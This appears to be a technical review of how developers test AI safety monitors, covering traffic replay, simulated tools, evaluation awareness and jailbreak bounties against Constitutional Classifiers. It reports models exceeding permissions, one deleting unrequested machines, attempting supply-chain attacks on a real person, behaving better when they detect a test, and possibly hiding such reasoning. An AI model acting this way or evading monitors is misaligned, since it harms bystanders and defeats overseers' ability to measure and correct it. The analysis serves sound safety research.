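To test how the monitor handled unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, the team removed the description of each transcript's category from the monitor's instructions and ran it on the same transcripts again. The monitor rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. People mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4, so most of these cases would not have reached a reviewer, although OpenAI was developing further checks for levels 1 and 2.

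### Failures too rare to replay

A replay can reveal a failure only if the failure occurs in the sample. If it happens in a share p of conversations, the chance of at least one case in n conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 30 million. A service with a million conversations a day would have this failure about every ten days, even though a replay of a million would probably miss it.

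A replay of one million conversations can't accurately estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in ten million. The expected count is a tenth of a case, so even a single case would suggest a rate ten times the true one, while finding none would suggest zero. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own experiments at one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain a behaviour that rare only 63% of the time, so a dependable estimate requires a larger sample even at this limit.

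Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards. If a tester can identify 1% of conversations that account for nearly all failures of some kind, replaying only those finds about a hundred times as many of these failures per conversation. But the correction depends on knowing which conversations contain the failures. A failure that occurs in an unexpected kind of conversation remains as rare as before, and one that requires a new ability may not occur in old conversations. No replay, however large, can include attackers who adapt to a new monitor.

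### Matching traffic that nobody may read

Some companies cannot replay conversations because privacy rules prevent their developers from reading or copying them. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute called ProxyDrift, which replaces real requests with synthetic ones that have similar statistics. Microsoft uses it in office software with hundreds of millions of users.

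Inside the protected environment, a language model describes each session by 21 properties, such as the user's intent, the level of formality and the type of document wanted. Only these descriptions leave the environment. The system uses them to learn how common each value is and which values go together, so that it doesn't, for example, pair a legal document with a casual tone. Each week it draws new combinations of values, and another language model writes a request to fit each one.

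To measure how well a test set matches production, Levit and colleagues compute a distance d between the two distributions for each property, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. They then compare it with the average distance after shuffling the test set's shares among the possible values:

$$\text{alignment} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{\text{average } d \text{ after shuffling}}\right)$$

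If the distance is 0.06 and the shuffled average is 0.6, the alignment is 0.9. The overall score is an average over all properties, with less weight on those that mostly repeat information from others. The synthetic requests score about 0.9, and a language model could not reliably tell them apart from requests written by people.

This should help a team estimate how many ordinary requests a monitor would wrongly flag, provided the flags depend on properties that the 21 descriptions capture. It is of little use for estimating how many harmful requests the monitor would miss, because rare values hardly affect the score. If one request in ten thousand is harmful and the test set contains none, the distance for a property that records harm is only about 0.007, so a test set with no attacks could still have nearly perfect alignment. A new way of disguising an attack may also leave all 21 properties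 unchanged.

### Reproducing an observed shift on labelled data

Replay uses real inputs but has no labels for them. A team can also take older, labeled data and alter it to resemble current production data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate a deployed model's performance before new labels arrive.

Their example is a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. One week, the recorded listening activity falls. Customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some customers to their records and entered zeros, in which case their behaviour hasn't changed and only the model's input is wrong. The data can look the same in both cases, but they affect the model's accuracy differently.

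Existing methods assume one explanation or the other. Importance weighting assumes that the customers changed, so it gives more weight to older customers with low activity. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that the records changed, so it alters the older customers' activity and keeps their labels. Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change and measured how far each method's estimate of the model's F1 score was from the truth:

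| What really changed | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software lost half the activity records | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works only when its assumption is right. When both changes occurred together, assuming that the model's score had not changed gave an error of 0.06, lower than either method's. A simulation can therefore match the observed inputs closely and still give a worse estimate than using no simulation, if it makes the wrong assumption about what changed.

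Leest and colleagues therefore record software faults as they happen, recreate them on the labelled data, and separately adjust for changes in the customers. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates. The datasets were not safety data, but safety monitors have the same problem. In Leong's experiment, truncating the long texts removed most of their harmful passages. A team that saw the resulting scores in production might conclude that users had become less harmful. If the team knew about the truncation, it could truncate its labelled examples in the same way and measure how many attacks the monitor now missed.

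The method can only rearrange or alter examples that the team already has. It can estimate what happens to a monitor's performance if a known kind of attack becomes five times as common, or if a fault removes part of each prompt. It can't do this for a new kind of attack, because the labelled data contains no examples of it to reweight.

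## Simulating tools, and models that recognise a test

A recorded conversation is enough to replay one chat reply, but not a task in which an agent uses tools. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times for a single request, and each call can change files or services in ways that affect what later calls return. Suppose a recording shows that the software's tests passed after the old model fixed a bug. That result no longer applies if the new model edits a different file, and the recording contains no output for a command that the old model never ran.

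Connecting the new model to the real systems would produce correct replies, but it could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In coding tests, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it did so rarely. One user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and killed active processes. Testers can also connect a model to real systems by accident. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic later found that a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

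### Imitating the tools

Williams and colleagues avoided live systems by having a language model write the replies that the tools would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had four aids:

- It could read the original trajectory. When the new model ran the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the same reply, including failures such as a lost connection. These matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
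- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run any command that didn't need the network.
- It could search a database of tool calls and replies from other conversations to see what a tool's replies normally look like.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

The original trajectory helps less once the new model takes a different path. The copy of the code still works then, but only for commands that depend on nothing outside it. A command that calls a live service may return newer data than the original agent saw.

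To measure realism, the team gave GPT-5.4 the start of a trajectory and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated version half the time. It chose the simulated version in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid helped by itself, and the benefits seemed to add up.

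The test was fairly demanding. Over eight rounds, the team used agents to improve the instructions of the simulator and the judge in turn. The judge could look for differences between models as well as flaws in the tools, because the real turns came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. A stronger judge might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The sample also included only trajectories for which OpenAI had the complete code, so the simulator may do worse on other kinds of work.

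### Convincing runs and accurate rates

A simulation can score near 50% and still get failure rates wrong. Suppose agents misbehave in 0.1% of real runs, and simulator errors double this to 0.2% but change nothing else. Even a judge that knew this, and always rejected the run with the misbehaviour, would choose the simulated run as the real one in 49.95% of pairs.

The average can also hide errors in opposite directions. A judge might recognise every simulated database query as fake but rate simulated file listings as more realistic than real ones because they look tidier. And a simulation that is easy to spot may still predict rates well if its flaw, such as an odd date format, doesn't affect what the agent does.

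Williams and colleagues also made a more direct check, as they did for chat, by replaying a model on its own past work. They found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the replays and in real internal traffic. This is better evidence than the judge's score, but it is an easy case because a model repeating its own task will often run the same commands, which lets the simulator copy many replies from the recording. A new model will depart from the recording more often.

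The team also forecast how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave in internal use, but did not report the rates observed afterwards. Unlike the chat forecasts, forecasts that rely on simulated tools have therefore not yet been compared with later outcomes.

### How often models recognise a test

Small flaws add up over a long run. If each simulated reply had a 1% chance of containing a contradiction that the agent notices, a run with 200 tool calls would have an 87% chance of at least one. The agent might then conclude that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

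If a model behaves well when it recognises a test, the behaviour the monitor should catch may never occur. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of its real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Then 10,000 staged tasks would contain about 10 acts of sabotage instead of 100. Ten cases are too few to estimate the monitor's miss rate precisely, and they all come from runs where the model did not recognise the test, which may be unusual in other ways. A tester who staged only 100 tasks would probably see no sabotage and so learn nothing about the miss rate.

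Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as real use or a test, which shows whether the model can tell the difference when asked. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Finally, they looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it doesn't think it is in a test.

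| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |
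| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

On the first and last measures, replay is far closer to real traffic than any of the ordinary tests are, and on the other measure it is far closer than the alignment tests are. The classifier relied mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic mainly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

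These replays had GPT-5.2 continue its own chats, so the table doesn't cover a new model or simulated tools. The chat forecasts provide a little evidence on new models. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would mention being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

The measures give very different results for the staged tests. In the reward-hacking tests, the classifier recognised every run as a test, but the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of runs. A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it, and may think about it without writing it down, so awareness could matter in anywhere from 1.2% to 100% of runs.

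Even the 26.8% rate for scheming depends heavily on one test. About 6,000 of the 10,000 runs came from a test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.7%. In 8 of the other 14 scheming tests, the model never mentioned an alignment test. Developers should therefore measure awareness in the particular test they plan to use.

High rates of metagaming can also make a monitor look better than it is. If a tester took the harmful examples from staged scheming tests and the harmless ones from real traffic, a rule that flagged all metagaming would flag 62% of the runs in the scheming tests and only 0.12% of real traffic. The rule might look like a useful scheming monitor, though it would mostly be detecting tests. Fomin's probes had the same problem, because they had learned to recognise the dataset a prompt came from.

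### Awareness that grows or goes unwritten

OpenAI traced some of this reasoning to the training of its o3 model. During a phase of training that aimed to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also increased on ordinary engineering tasks. It rose even in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

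Metagaming doesn't always make a model behave well. In one test, a model learns that a high score will stop its developers from deploying it. Between the end of capabilities training and release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. So a tester can't correct a measured failure rate by assuming that awareness always lowers it.

In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had become better motivated or had just stopped writing such thoughts down. If it had just stopped writing them down, searching its reasoning would show a low rate of awareness however often it recognised the test. In real use, after manual review, OpenAI confirmed written metagaming in only about 0.01% of internal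 Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies, in samples from different models.

### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used simulated tools to study an incident in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, those tests gave agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, the model treated this person as part of the simulation.

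UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the follow-up study, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The researchers restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, like those agents use when their history grows too long. A language model without internet access wrote the tool replies. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

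Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions, although it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model's answer to a direct question about its situation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do during a task, which is a reason to be cautious about awareness measures that rely on asking.

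Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Each model worked on a difficult cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and the team counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Runs in which the model's reasoning stated that tool replies were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
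| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The trends for both companies' models are hard to interpret, for opposite reasons. The rise among OpenAI's models may be partly an effect of the simulation, since a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no one to get hurt. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 may have improved partly because they suspected an alignment test and held back. They mentioned this suspicion much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement is real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree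 about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains it.

When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical barriers in the simulation, not harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's 0% might therefore rise in an environment where attacks are easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% may also be too low.

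AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tried to make its simulation realistic by giving the simulating model tools for details it often got wrong, such as file hashes, and by letting it rewrite its reply when the tested model noticed a mistake. GPT-6 Astra still found real errors, and reported others that reviewers could not confirm. Repairing errors a model has noticed helps only if the model isn't already suspicious for other reasons.

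Real containers can give a test away too. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that identified the institute by name from inside one of its isolated environments, despite initial countermeasures. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) staged work for coding assistants that the tested models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. That result is from April, and a tester would have to check again with a model like GPT-6 Astra.

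A model's behaviour still matters when the model says its environment is simulated, because models also say this when it is false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which such reasoning appeared in 0.76% of real internal traffic. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. This seems right, given an incident in which Mythos 5 said a real person was not real.

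All of this evidence is about models rather than monitors. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, so we can't tell from its results how many of these attacks a monitor would have caught.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Staged tests are still needed, even though models rarely recognise replay as a test. Replay produces only the failures that ordinary work provokes, and a rare failure may not occur even in a large replay. When UK AISI staged tests of whether models would continue sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, which would give about 70 cases in 1,000 runs. Staging is also the only responsible way to collect examples of actions that would be dangerous in a live system.

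The two methods can give opposite answers about which of two models is safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra had about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's staged test, Astra attempted an attack more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, since ordinary coding rarely resembles a hard security exercise in which everything else has failed. Astra's belief that the tools were fake may also have raised its attack rate. A team that looked only at the replay would expect its monitor to have less to catch with Astra, and could be badly wrong if someone used Astra for security work.

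For a content monitor that watches agents, replay is the better source of harmless runs, but staged tests are often the only practical source of harmful ones. The tester then needs to check that the monitor isn't just responding to signs of a test rather than to harm. To do this, the tester can also run it on harmless staged runs, and report its miss rate separately for harmful runs in which the model mentioned a test and those in which it didn't. If the monitor missed 5% of the harmful runs that mentioned a test and 30% of those that didn't, the 30% would be the better guide to real use, where models seldom mention tests.

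## Red-team campaigns

Of the four methods, only red-team campaigns normally include an opponent who adapts. Participants attack a working system, and when it blocks them, they can reword the request or try another approach, as real attackers do.

Nearly every query in a red-team campaign is an attack, so a developer has to measure the monitor's false positive rate on a separate sample of real traffic, using the same threshold. With different thresholds, the monitor could look excellent on both tests by blocking almost everything in the campaign and almost nothing in the real traffic.

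Anthropic has published both kinds of result for its Constitutional Classifiers. These monitors are meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on synthetic conversations that a language model generates from written rules on what to allow and block.

### A private bounty and a public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first campaign, a bounty for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. They selected participants for experience, available time and ethical judgement. A week-long public demonstration followed in February 2025, and Anthropic's own account of it gives the results. The two campaigns differed in almost every respect:

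| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339, with no selection |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over seven days |
| Task | Ten questions on all four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Monitor | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Probably a later version with far fewer refusals |
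| Feedback | One retry after learning which answers had passed | Immediate grading by a program |
| Highest prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

None of the 113 reports in the bounty answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six questions at that level. The prototype monitor withstood this group of attackers, but it refused nearly half of ordinary requests, so no developer could have released it. The bounty therefore did not show that a usable monitor could withstand the same attackers.

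No participant answered all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration. Four did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their strategies universal and another borderline. If the demonstration had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have reported no universal jailbreak.

The counts don't show that the second monitor was weaker or that open participation works better than invitations. If the two systems had been equally hard to break per hour of effort, a single success would have had a 44% chance of falling in the demonstration, because it accounted for 44% of the hours. The hours are also rough estimates (the 90% interval for the bounty is 3,242 to 7,417). The number of participants in the demonstration equals the number who passed the first question, so it apparently leaves out everyone who failed that question.

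Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no program to confirm that an answer is correct and detailed, and would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could retrain them and investigate users who repeatedly set them off. The task was harder in other ways, since real attackers have no deadline and don't stop once an answer is good enough for a prize. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives.

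Participants also adapt to the test itself. Many of the most successful bounty reports exploited the automatic grading more than any weakness in the classifiers, so their answers probably scored much higher than their usefulness warranted. Another report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. That finding is useful because an attacker could exploit the same fault in a real service, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

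### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four versions of the classifiers. The previous-generation version checks prompts and replies separately, while the exchange classifier reads each reply together with its prompt. The two-stage version runs a small classifier on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the fourth version, a probe on Claude's activations replaces the small classifier, and its score also counts towards the final decision.

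The main measure is the number of serious vulnerabilities per query. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This differs from a miss rate because an attacker may get hundreds of single harmful replies past a monitor without finding an attack that works on six questions.

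To see how much the counts reveal, suppose that the number of vulnerabilities in a campaign follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. If a campaign finds k vulnerabilities, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from λ_L to λ_U, where

$$\sum_{i=k}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda_L}\lambda_L^i}{i!} = 0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda_U}\lambda_U^i}{i!} = 0.025$$

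For the final version, k is 1, so the limits are 0.025 and 5.57 vulnerabilities. This is 0.1 to 28.1 per million queries, given the 198,000 queries made.

| Version | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
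| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The last-generation rate of 18.7 lies inside the interval of every newer version. If the last-generation and final versions were equally hard to break, there would be about a 15% chance that the final version had at most one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities. In a January 2026 summary, Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old system, there would be about a 25% chance of a result at least this good.

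Pooling the three newer versions gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable about 4.5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably better than the old one, but the counts are too small to show which is best. If the true rates of the two-stage and final versions were 8.8 and 5.1 per million, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need nearly eight million queries for each version, and the campaign against the final version had 198,000.

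Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They assume that vulnerabilities are found independently of one another, but one skilled participant may find several related ones, and another may send thousands of queries that differ by a few words.

The campaigns also changed between versions. For the last two, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000, cut the rewards for less universal attacks, gave participants sample questions with grading rubrics, and replaced four of the eight target questions. The choice of questions could matter a great deal, since in the original bounty more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the model to matter less than the classifier.

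Even the number of queries depends partly on the monitor. The team counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. A more permissive classifier would refuse fewer queries, so some genuine attackers might fall below the limit.

The time to find a vulnerability has a similar problem. The final version's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues note is the longest minimum time for any version. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

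### What the experts found

The two-stage version is the clearest case of a mismatch between a campaign and later evidence. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks using substantial effort and automated tools.

Finding none in 569,000 queries puts the rate below about 5.3 per million with 95% confidence, but only for the same kind of participant under the same rules. A developer of such a monitor should worry most about attackers with better tools and more time.

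The final version did best in the bounty, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report an expert campaign against it. The two-stage version shows why a developer shouldn't assume that experts would also fail against the final version.

The mismatch also undermines an attempt to turn the bounty results into an estimate of real harm. Sharma and colleagues imagine a process with 50 steps, each of which has to succeed. A person with an unguarded model has a 95% chance at each step. With the prototype classifiers, the person gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, and otherwise gets a partial one, which lowers the chance to 50%. The average chance per step is then

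$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. This reduction assumes that the classifiers block each step independently. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because it works on nearly every question, so a person who had one that gave full detail would again have about a 7.7% chance. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not an estimate. It shows why they concentrate on universal jailbreaks, but using it to forecast risk would require knowing how likely attackers are to have one.

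### Refusals in real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how many queries the same four monitors refused in production, which makes their results much more useful than a red-team campaign alone. They had calibrated the first three versions on WildChat beforehand.

| Version | Calibration on WildChat | Refused or flagged in production |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.1% refused | 0.073% |
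| Exchange classifier | 0.1% refused | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 0.1% flagged by the larger classifier alone | 0.036% |
| Final | None given for the complete system | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from the month of shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5's traffic. It can't be used to test a WildChat forecast, because the paper doesn't give one for the complete system.

For the other versions, WildChat overestimated the production rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. Part of the gap for the two-stage version comes from the calibration itself. The first-stage classifier has to pass an exchange on before the larger one can flag it, so the whole system flags no more than the larger classifier would alone. That explanation doesn't apply to the exchange classifier. It had the same 0.1% target as the last-generation version, so a developer who knew only the WildChat figures would have expected the same number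 of refusals from both, but it refused about half as much real traffic.

A twofold difference matters because there is so much harmless traffic. On a service with a million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.036% means 360 refusals and 0.073% means 730. If the number of correct refusals is the same, the lower rate also doubles the share that are correct. If people review every refusal and each takes five minutes, the extra 370 add about 31 hours a day. An error of this size is unimportant, though, for deciding whether the monitor is usable at all. WildChat correctly predicted that all three versions would refuse less than one query in a thousand, far below the prototype's 44%.

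The choice of baseline can make an improvement look much larger. In its summary, Anthropic says the final version refuses 87% less than the original classifiers (0.05% versus 0.38%). The 0.38% is an increase measured on 5,000 conversations in the first paper, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant. Compared with the last-generation version in the later paper, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, the final version refuses about a third less. The exchange and two-stage versions refused less than the final one.

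An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the external classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Chemists make up a small part of the traffic, so the overall rate could be low even if the monitor constantly flagged their harmless requests.

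### Old attacks against a new monitor

The easiest way to test a monitor is to collect a set of attacks once and run it against every new version. Sharma and colleagues did this with about 10,000 generated attacks on an improved version of the classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. More than half used methods not in the training data, and some were designed to get past classifiers. No single method got Claude to answer all ten target questions, so the team suggested that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

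Participants in the public demonstration soon found a universal jailbreak against what was probably the same version. The fixed test measured the monitor against attacks that people had already thought of, while the participants could invent others. The 4.4% figure may still have been accurate for the attacks in that test.

Attacks reused from an earlier campaign have a different bias. When Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the bounty's queries, 14% succeeded against Claude with its ordinary safety training and 0.5% succeeded with both the input and output classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the monitor. The improved classifiers did better than the prototype on these queries while refusing only about 1.7% of production traffic. But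 Sharma and colleagues warn that this comparison may not be representative, because nobody had designed the queries to defeat the improved version.

Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from past campaigns to choose among classifier designs. They left out participants whose exchanges had been used in training, which was sensible because it kept the test from rewarding a classifier for recognising one person's style. Their best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. They chose the weights for combining two classifiers on this same test set, which makes those results slightly optimistic, though equal weights did almost as well for the best combination. They conclude that developers still need regular human campaigns, because repeated work on a fixed set can produce a monitor that is good only at that set.

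Automated attacks can adapt too. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three models checked every apparent success. Most of the successes came from programs that revised their attacks in response to the model's replies. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, so a test limited to them would have made both models look almost unbreakable. Similarly, the detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week was nearly perfect on its timeline but did very poorly on machine-optimised prompts.

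### Which attackers predict failure best

Several of these monitors and models faced more than one kind of attacker, so the results of one test can be compared with what others managed:

| Test | Result | What others achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, improved first-generation classifiers | No method answered every question | A participant in the public demonstration found a universal jailbreak |
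| Bounty, two-stage classifiers | No universal jailbreak | Experts found universal jailbreaks |
| Bounty and expert tests, Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak, some narrow ones | Someone reported another narrow one within days of release |

In each of the first two rows, the stronger attackers found a kind of failure that the weaker test had missed. A fixed set of attacks is therefore best for checking that a new version hasn't become worse at stopping those attacks. A bounty brings in new ideas for attacks, but its result depends on who takes part and how long they keep trying.

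Paid or government experts find more, so the fact that they found a jailbreak isn't very informative. Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute's testers broke every system they examined. The time they needed rose for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. It also varied by subject, from about 10 minutes for some harmful content to 5 hours for biological misuse. A developer who tested only the biology monitor would greatly overestimate how hard the same model is to misuse for other purposes.

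Automated attacks used to be weaker than human ones against the best monitors. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a fully automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that, according to Anthropic, would have met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. Developing the attack took months of expert work, but the final run took about 660,000 queries, fewer than the bounty participants sent to the last-generation classifiers. Counted as one success in 660,000 queries, its success rate would be only 1.5 per million, lower than any of the four rates in the campaigns. Successes per query is therefore a poor measure of danger, because one reusable attack can matter more than a dozen that are hard to repeat.

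UK AISI ran these attacks with accounts that were exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, the many flagged queries would probably have led to a ban, so the test shows that the classifier can fail but doesn't show that the whole service would have failed. UK AISI recommends that developers also monitor patterns across many queries. To test such a defence, a campaign has to include account bans and let attackers try to avoid them, which most bounties don't do.

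### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. A public bounty brought about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work, according to SC Media, a security news site. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked only on particular tasks. In Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

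A tenfold difference is much stronger evidence for a ranking than a difference between one vulnerability and five. But Anthropic cautions that the automated tasks were mostly simple and unlike real cyberattacks, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex tasks, so the 5.4% figure is a poor predictor of how often a real attacker would succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reasonably concludes only that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

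Three days after the system card was published, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and the company disabled it for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it understood the reason to be a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it says other public models could find them too. Anthropic later restored access.

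The campaign's results were a reasonably good predictor of this kind of failure. Testers had already found two narrow jailbreaks, so a third was no surprise, and the report didn't contradict the finding that nobody had a universal one. But the campaign couldn't show whether a narrow jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. Simon Willison, a software developer, had raised a related objection to the original bounty in 2025, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

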